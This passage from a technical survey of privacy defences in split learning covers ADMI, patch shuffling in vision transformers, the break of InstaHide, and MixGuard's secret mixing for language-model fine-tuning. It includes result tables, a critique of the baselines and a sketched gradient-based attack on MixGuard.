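ADMI, the study's own defence, combines the mutual information penalty on the prompt with a second penalty that pushes the client's tail away from its pretrained version. The client first trains its layers for two epochs without sending gradients, while the server's blocks stay fixed. A small adapter network carries information directly from the client's head to its tail, so the answer no longer depends only on what the server returns.

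ADMI slowed generation by 18% to 25% and lengthened training by 27% to 57%. Its protection was weaker on general questions with Qwen2.5-7B, where PIDI still recovered answers with a score of 0.49 and applying the pretrained tail reached 0.76. All the attacks on answers started from that pretrained tail. A server that knew some of the client's answers could train a new tail to fit them, but the study does not test this.

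## Secret shuffling and mixing of private data: from patch shuffling to MixGuard

A client can scramble its activations with a secret instead of adding noise. The server computes on the scrambled version, and the client unscrambles the result. This takes far less computing than encryption, but it protects the data only if the server cannot work out the secret. An older, simpler method shuffles the pieces of a picture. MixGuard, published in June 2026, applies secret scrambling to language models by mixing each private text with decoys.

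### Shuffling the patches of a picture

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, typically 196 of them, and turns each into a token. It adds a position embedding to each token to record where the patch was, then runs the tokens through transformer blocks. In each block, attention replaces every token with a weighted average over all tokens, using weights that depend only on the tokens' contents. The other layers process each token separately. The order of the tokens therefore doesn't matter once the model has added the position embeddings.

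Let the rows of a matrix Z be the tokens, and let P be a permutation matrix that reorders them. Attention computes softmax(S)ZW_V, where S = ZW_Q(ZW_K)ᵀ/√d, the W matrices are learned weights and d is a fixed size. Replacing Z with PZ turns S into PSPᵀ, so the output becomes

P softmax(S) Pᵀ · PZW_V = P softmax(S) ZW_V,

because PᵀP is the identity matrix. This is the original output in the new order. If the client sends patches in the order 3, 1, 2, the results come back in that order, and the client can rearrange them before it runs its final layers.

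Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, proved this for whole transformer encoders. They also proved that shuffling doesn't change the updates to the server's weights, since each update is a sum over tokens. A vision transformer scored 97.65% on CIFAR-10 whether or not they shuffled the test data. Training with shuffling gave 97.73%, compared with 97.75% without it.

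Yao, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning via Patch Shuffling over Transformers*, had earlier used shuffling in the vanilla arrangement, where the server makes the prediction and the client never restores the order. They removed the position embeddings so that the tokens would not carry their positions, which lowered accuracy somewhat. They also tried two stronger versions, batch shuffling, which exchanges patches between pictures in the same batch, and spectral shuffling, which converts the tokens to frequencies before shuffling them. To test privacy, they trained a decoder on the private training data, which gave the attacker more information than a real server would have.

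| Dataset | Protection | Accuracy | SSIM of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | None | 91.05% | 0.670 |
| CelebA | Gaussian noise | 87.35% | 0.424 |
| CelebA | Batch shuffling | 89.18% | 0.222 |
| CelebA | Spectral shuffling | 88.21% | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 98.36% | 0.367 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch shuffling | 96.99% | 0.104 |

The CelebA task is to predict 40 attributes of a face, many of them rare, so a model can reach high accuracy by usually predicting "no". Yao and colleagues therefore also report a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. It fell from 0.727 to 0.660 with batch shuffling and 0.631 with spectral shuffling, a larger loss than the accuracies suggest.

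Yao and colleagues' privacy definition requires that every order of the patches be equally likely to produce the data the server sees. There are about 10³⁶⁵ ways to order 196 patches, but an attacker might narrow them down by matching neighbouring patches, as people do with jigsaw pieces. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that adjacent patches are correlated, but the jigsaw solver they ran against batch shuffling failed. The definition covers only the order of the patches, so it doesn't protect a name badge or a scar that fits inside one patch.

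### Putting the patches back

Xu and colleagues' method keeps full accuracy because the client adds the position embeddings before it shuffles, so each token still carries its position when it reaches the server. On CelebA, adding this shuffling to Gaussian noise lowered the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.457 to 0.167 and left accuracy at 88.8%. However, Xu and colleagues did not test an attacker that first tries to restore the order.

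Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, built an attacker that undoes the shuffling. It runs public pictures through the client's layers and trains a small transformer to predict each token's original position. It then sorts the tokens by predicted position and passes them to an ordinary decoder. On ImageNet photographs, shuffling lowered the average SSIM of the ordinary decoder alone from 0.700 to 0.246. With the position predictor, reconstructions were about as good as without shuffling, even when the client ran many blocks.

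Leggio and colleagues then removed the position embeddings, as Yao and colleagues had, and retrained the client's blocks to work without them. With two to eight blocks on the client, the SSIM was 0.355 to 0.385 and accuracy was 78.3% to 81.4%, which they describe as a small loss. Some information about position remains in the contents of the patches, since sky is usually at the top of a photograph. Training the client's blocks to defeat a position predictor lowered the SSIM to between 0.211 and 0.290, but reduced accuracy by another 6 to 13 points.

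Shuffling also suits text poorly. Models that generate text let each token attend only to earlier ones, so changing the order changes the result. Even when shuffled, the words of a patient note would reveal much of what it is about. A client can hide the contents of records as well as their order by blending several records together. *Visual Transformer Meets CutMix for Improved Accuracy, Communication Efficiency, and Data Privacy* (2022) moved toward this by combining patches from different pictures and shuffling them, with a slight loss of accuracy.

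### How InstaHide failed

*InstaHide* (2020), by Huang, Song, Li and Arora, was a well-known attempt to protect private pictures. It averages each one with another private picture and several public ones, using random weights, and then randomly flips the sign of each pixel in the mixture. A model trains directly on the results. In the paper's tests, the method withstood several attacks, including averaging many mixtures of the same picture.

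They also published a challenge, which *InstaHide's Sample Complexity When Mixing Two Private Images* (2020) describes. It contained 5,000 mixtures made from 100 private pictures, each combining two private and four public pictures. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 in three steps:

1. They took the absolute value of every pixel, which made the sign flips irrelevant.
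2. They trained a neural network to recognise when two mixtures contained the same private picture, and grouped the mixtures accordingly.
3. They treated the mixtures as a system of linear equations, with the public pictures as noise, and solved for the private ones.

Each private picture appeared in about 100 mixtures, so the attacker had many equations for each unknown. Blending more pictures into each mixture made the attack stronger. If the attacker knew exactly which public pictures the client had drawn from, a single mixture was usually enough. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2021) attacked a version that varies the private pictures before mixing them.

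Carlini and colleagues also proved that no encoding of a dataset can be both useful for training and perfectly private. If a model trained on the encoded data has at least 51% accuracy, an attacker can distinguish the encodings of two datasets that differ in one record slightly better than by guessing. This advantage can be as small as a constant divided by the number of records, so the theorem alone does not imply that an attacker can reconstruct anything. InstaHide failed because attackers could easily cancel its secrets or solve for them.

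*TextHide* (2020) applied similar mixing to text representations and altered them with secret masks. In its tests, combining mixing with even small masks made a gradient-matching attack infeasible.

### MixGuard: mixing that the client can undo

MixGuard differs from InstaHide in that the client knows how it made each mixture and reverses the mixing after the server has done its part. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, designed it for fine-tuning language models in the U-shaped arrangement with a semi-honest server. One training step works as follows:

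1. The client inserts secret random tokens at random places in its private text, 20 for classification tasks and 40 for text generation.
2. It runs its first layers on this text and on k − 1 decoy texts, which gives k representations.
3. It draws m secret signs, each +1 or −1, and a secret mixing matrix A of m rows and k columns with no negative entries. Multiplying each row by its sign and adding the rows must give 1 in the target's column and 0 in every decoy's column.
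4. It combines the representations into m mixtures using A, scrambles these with a secret invertible matrix B and sends the m results.
5. The server runs its layers on each message separately and returns the outputs.
6. The client multiplies the outputs by B⁻¹ and adds them up with the secret signs.
7. A small calibration network on the client corrects the sum, and the client's last layers compute the loss.
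8. The client adds noise to the gradient before the server uses it, with more noise when the calibration network made a larger correction.

In most experiments, k and m are both 3, so each text has two decoys and the client sends three messages.

Suppose the target is 4 and the only decoy is 10. The rows of A are (1.5, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.7), and their signs are +1 and −1. The signed columns add up to 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, as required. The two mixtures are 6 + 7 = 13 and 2 + 7 = 9, and their difference is the target, 4.

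If the client sent 13 and 9, the server could find the target by trying the possible signs, so the client also applies B. B, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, 2), turns the mixtures into 13 + 9 = 22 and 13 + 18 = 31. The client can reverse this because it knows B.

The mixing cancels exactly only if the server's layers are linear. If the server squares each number, 13 and 9 become 169 and 81. Their difference is 88, but the correct result is 16, the square of the target. Mixing with B can make the error larger. Squaring 22 and 31 gives 484 and 961, and the client gets −470 after applying B⁻¹ and the signs.

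The calibration network has to correct such errors. The client and server train it on public texts, where the client can safely send the unmixed representation too and get the correct result for comparison. During private training, they update the network on public data after every step.

The network receives only the combined result, not the decoy, so it can learn a typical correction but not the exact one. In the squaring example without B, the result for the target 4 is 88 with a decoy of 10, 60 with a decoy of 5, and 32 with a decoy of 0. Real representations have thousands of numbers per token, which give the network more information to use.

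### Accuracy on eight tasks

Chen and colleagues tested MixGuard on four classification and four generation tasks with two small open language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2-1B. The table shows four of the tasks, including CoLA (grammar) and RTE (implication), which Mai and colleagues also used. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. In WebNLG, the model describes structured facts, and its output is scored with BLEU from 0 to 100. "Plain mixing", a simpler baseline, blends representations without MixGuard's secrets. Each pair of results lists Qwen3 first.

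| Method | CoLA accuracy | RTE accuracy | GSM8K correct answers | WebNLG BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 83.8% / 84.5% | 87.0% / 78.3% | 46.9% / 25.4% | 43.22 / 42.84 |
| DP-SGD | 84.5% / 85.0% | 61.0% / 77.9% | 46.1% / 18.7% | 41.17 / 0.00 |
| DP-Forward | 78.6% / 83.8% | 58.5% / 74.0% | 46.7% / 23.2% | 43.11 / 41.49 |
| Split-and-Denoise | 30.9% / 69.1% | 52.9% / 47.1% | – | – |
| Plain mixing | 49.8% / 74.2% | 71.5% / 72.6% | 46.1% / 22.5% | 42.25 / 40.76 |
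| MixGuard | 84.6% / 83.9% | 86.6% / 78.3% | 45.5% / 23.6% | 39.65 / 41.66 |

MixGuard stayed within two points of the unprotected model on CoLA, RTE and GSM8K. Its largest loss was on WebNLG with Qwen3, where BLEU fell from 43.22 to 39.65, the lowest score among the protections compared. Chen and colleagues suggest that turning structured data into text is more sensitive to the secret tokens or to errors in the approximation.

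Repeating the CoLA experiment with ten random seeds gave an average of 84.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Results on other tasks may be less stable. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, MixGuard scores 83.6% with Llama in the main results but about 72% in a later comparison that appears to use the same setting.

### Resistance to the standard attacks

These are the ROUGE-L scores of the text recovered from Qwen3 by SIP, which uses the activations, and TAG, which uses the gradients.

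| Method | CoLA: SIP | CoLA: TAG | RTE: SIP | RTE: TAG | GSM8K: SIP | GSM8K: TAG | WebNLG: SIP | WebNLG: TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.622 | 0.452 | 0.758 | 0.509 | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.663 | 0.700 |
| DP-SGD | 0.573 | 0.476 | 0.750 | 0.505 | 0.738 | 0.742 | 0.658 | 0.378 |
| DP-Forward | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.542 | 0.380 | 0.570 | 0.740 | 0.439 | 0.687 |
| Split-and-Denoise | 0.604 | 0.269 | 0.755 | 0.389 | – | – | – | – |
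| MixGuard | 0.135 | 0.240 | 0.059 | 0.185 | 0.042 | 0.303 | 0.082 | 0.292 |

MixGuard had the lowest score in every column. With Llama, SIP scored between 0.019 and 0.061 on these four tasks. The gradients leaked more, and TAG still reached 0.303 on GSM8K with both models.

The results for BiSR, which refines SIP's guess, are harder to trust. BiSR beat SIP on every dataset in Qin and colleagues' experiments, but here it scored 0.116 on unprotected CoLA data, while SIP alone scored 0.622. The refinement must have made the guess much worse, so MixGuard's BiSR score of 0.092 is little evidence that MixGuard protects the data.

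### Were the baselines well tuned?

Chen and colleagues do not report an epsilon or a noise level for the noise-based methods. The results suggest that some of these methods added too little noise to protect anything and that others did not work properly.

Split-and-Denoise appears to have failed completely. Its accuracies on CoLA were 30.9% with one model and 69.1% with the other, which add up to 100%, as do its two results on RTE and its two on film reviews. This would happen if each model gave the same answer to every question and the two models gave opposite answers. Yet the SIP attack recovered almost as much text as it did without protection. Noise strong enough to destroy the classifier should also have hindered the attack, so the fault probably lies in how the method was adapted. Mai and colleagues designed it for using a finished model, while these experiments use it for fine-tuning.

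With Llama, DP-SGD scored exactly 0 on both WebNLG and a dialogue summarisation task, but with Qwen3 it scored 41.17 on WebNLG and close to normal on summarisation. A more careful choice of noise and learning rate would probably have avoided the zero scores. DP-SGD also failed to stop SIP, which is unsurprising because it adds no noise to the activations.

The comparison with DP-Forward is more informative. On RTE with Qwen3, DP-Forward lost 28.5 points of accuracy and still let SIP recover text with a score of 0.542. More noise would improve its privacy but lower its accuracy further, so MixGuard clearly did better against this attack. But on GSM8K, DP-Forward was slightly more accurate than MixGuard and could have used more noise. Testing each method at several noise levels would have allowed a comparison at equal accuracy.

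### What each part contributes

Chen and colleagues removed parts of MixGuard one at a time. These are the results on GSM8K with Qwen3:

| Version | Correct answers | SIP | TAG | BiSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45.5% | 0.042 | 0.303 | 0.106 |
| No secret tokens | 46.4% | 0.267 | 0.388 | 0.211 |
| No calibration | 35.0% | 0.098 | 0.565 | 0.358 |
| No gradient noise | 30.9% | 0.043 | 0.390 | 0.175 |
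| No secret tokens or gradient noise | 47.9% | 0.266 | 0.475 | 0.255 |

The secret tokens provide much of the protection against SIP. They are not used on CoLA, because random words would make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical.

Oddly, removing the gradient noise lowered accuracy by almost 15 points, but removing the secret tokens as well restored it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tokens destabilise training and that the noise compensates. Chance may also have played a part, since they report repeated runs only for CoLA.

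Removing the calibration network also increased leakage. On CoLA, the SIP score rose from 0.135 to 0.594, close to the 0.622 for unprotected data. Chen and colleagues explain that calibration lets the approximate representations differ more from the true ones. But SIP uses only what the client sends to the server, and the calibration network acts on what the server returns. The network can affect what the client sends only indirectly, through the training of the first layers, and such a large effect seems unlikely. The run may have changed something else, such as the mixing.

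Removing the calibration network may also remove the gradient noise, because the amount of noise depends on the size of the network's correction. This would partly explain the gradient attack results, but on CoLA, removing the noise alone raised TAG's score only from 0.240 to 0.268, while removing calibration raised it to 0.488.

Raising the number of mixed texts from 3 to 10 lowered TAG's score on CoLA slightly, from 0.255 to 0.210, but it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 44.3% to 40.7% and lengthened training by more than 40%. Sending five messages instead of three lowered TAG's score on GSM8K from 0.298 to 0.176. Sending more than five brought little further benefit.

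### Computing time and traffic

On CoLA, MixGuard took 0.113 seconds and 40 megabytes of traffic per text, compared with 0.037 seconds and 8 megabytes for unprotected split learning. Unprotected split learning makes four transfers of about 2 megabytes each. MixGuard makes each of these transfers three times, once per message, which totals 24 megabytes. Its calibration step on public data adds the other 16 megabytes.

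Training on CoLA, a set of 8,551 short sentences, exchanged about 1,000 gigabytes in total. Sending this much data over a one-gigabit connection would take more than two hours, while the computation took 48 minutes. Scaling up from measurements on a much smaller model, Chen and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption would need about 4,455 seconds and 1,920 megabytes per text.

The calibration network is optional after training, and leaving it out changed accuracy by at most 1.3 points in the four tasks tested. Such a small change is hard to explain if the client still mixes its texts when it uses the finished model, because the network is supposed to correct the errors that mixing causes. Chen and colleagues do not state whether the client does. If it doesn't, and the server still runs the middle layers, the server receives the user's prompts unprotected.

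### Can the server undo the mixing?

Chen and colleagues tested attackers who know how MixGuard works but not its secrets. These attackers train a network to predict the target's representation from the three messages. One attacker trains it on the public texts that the client sends both mixed and unmixed for calibration. Another uses a larger public collection and simulates its own random matrices.

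The first attacker scored at most 0.147. The second reached 0.261 on CoLA and 0.292 on GSM8K when the experiment left out the secret tokens. With the tokens, it scored at most 0.032. The CoLA setup never uses secret tokens, so the relevant result there is 0.261, almost twice the 0.135 from ordinary SIP.

Both attackers need one network that works for every possible choice of A and B. Carlini and colleagues instead solved for the secrets of particular mixtures, and a similar approach looks promising here. In the numerical example, the server has the messages 22 and 31, and the client's decoding amounts to calculating 3 × 22 − 2 × 31 = 4. A server that knew the weights 3 and −2 could calculate the target's representation directly. The server's non-linear layers would not prevent this, because the messages it receives are still linear mixtures.

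The gradients appear to reveal the weights. The client combines the server's two outputs in the same way, as 3 times the first minus 2 times the second. If g is the gradient for the combined result, the chain rule gives 3g for the first output and −2g for the second. The server needs both gradients to train its layers, and their ratio gives it the weights up to a common factor. It then only has to find that factor, for example from the usual size of the activations.

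The same reasoning applies to three messages, which have three weights. The gradient noise does not help because, according to the equations, the client adds it to g before dividing the gradient among the messages. All the gradients then contain the same noise, so their ratios do not change. If the client added separate noise to each gradient, the server could still estimate the ratios by averaging over up to a million numbers per message, unless the noise were many times larger than the gradient.

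If the code follows the equations, a semi-honest server can therefore undo the mixing in every training step and run SIP on the result. The recovered text would still contain the secret tokens, but these are random and should be fairly easy to spot among ordinary words. Chen and colleagues did not test this attack.

Repeated mixtures give the server a second way to attack, even without gradients. Chen and colleagues train for three epochs, so the server receives three sets of messages for each private text, each with new decoys and matrices. The private text's representation is a weighted sum of the messages in every set. Two sets with different decoys normally share only this representation, up to its scale, just as two crossing planes share only a line. Standard linear algebra can find this shared part and identify which sets belong to the same text, as the second step of the InstaHide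 attack did for pictures.

The match would not be exact, because the client's first layers change slightly between epochs. In the pseudocode, the client draws the secret tokens only once, before training starts. Drawing new tokens for each epoch would make the comparison much harder, though it would not help on CoLA.

No proof limits what a server could learn in these or other ways. The theorem by Carlini and colleagues does not settle the question, because it concerns encodings on which anyone can train a model, while MixGuard's client keeps the secrets needed for decoding. In secret sharing, a client can hide data completely from a single server by adding uniformly random masks. MixGuard instead uses ordinary text as decoys and hides hundreds of thousands of numbers with a few random weights. Chen and colleagues warn that the method does not eliminate all privacy risks.
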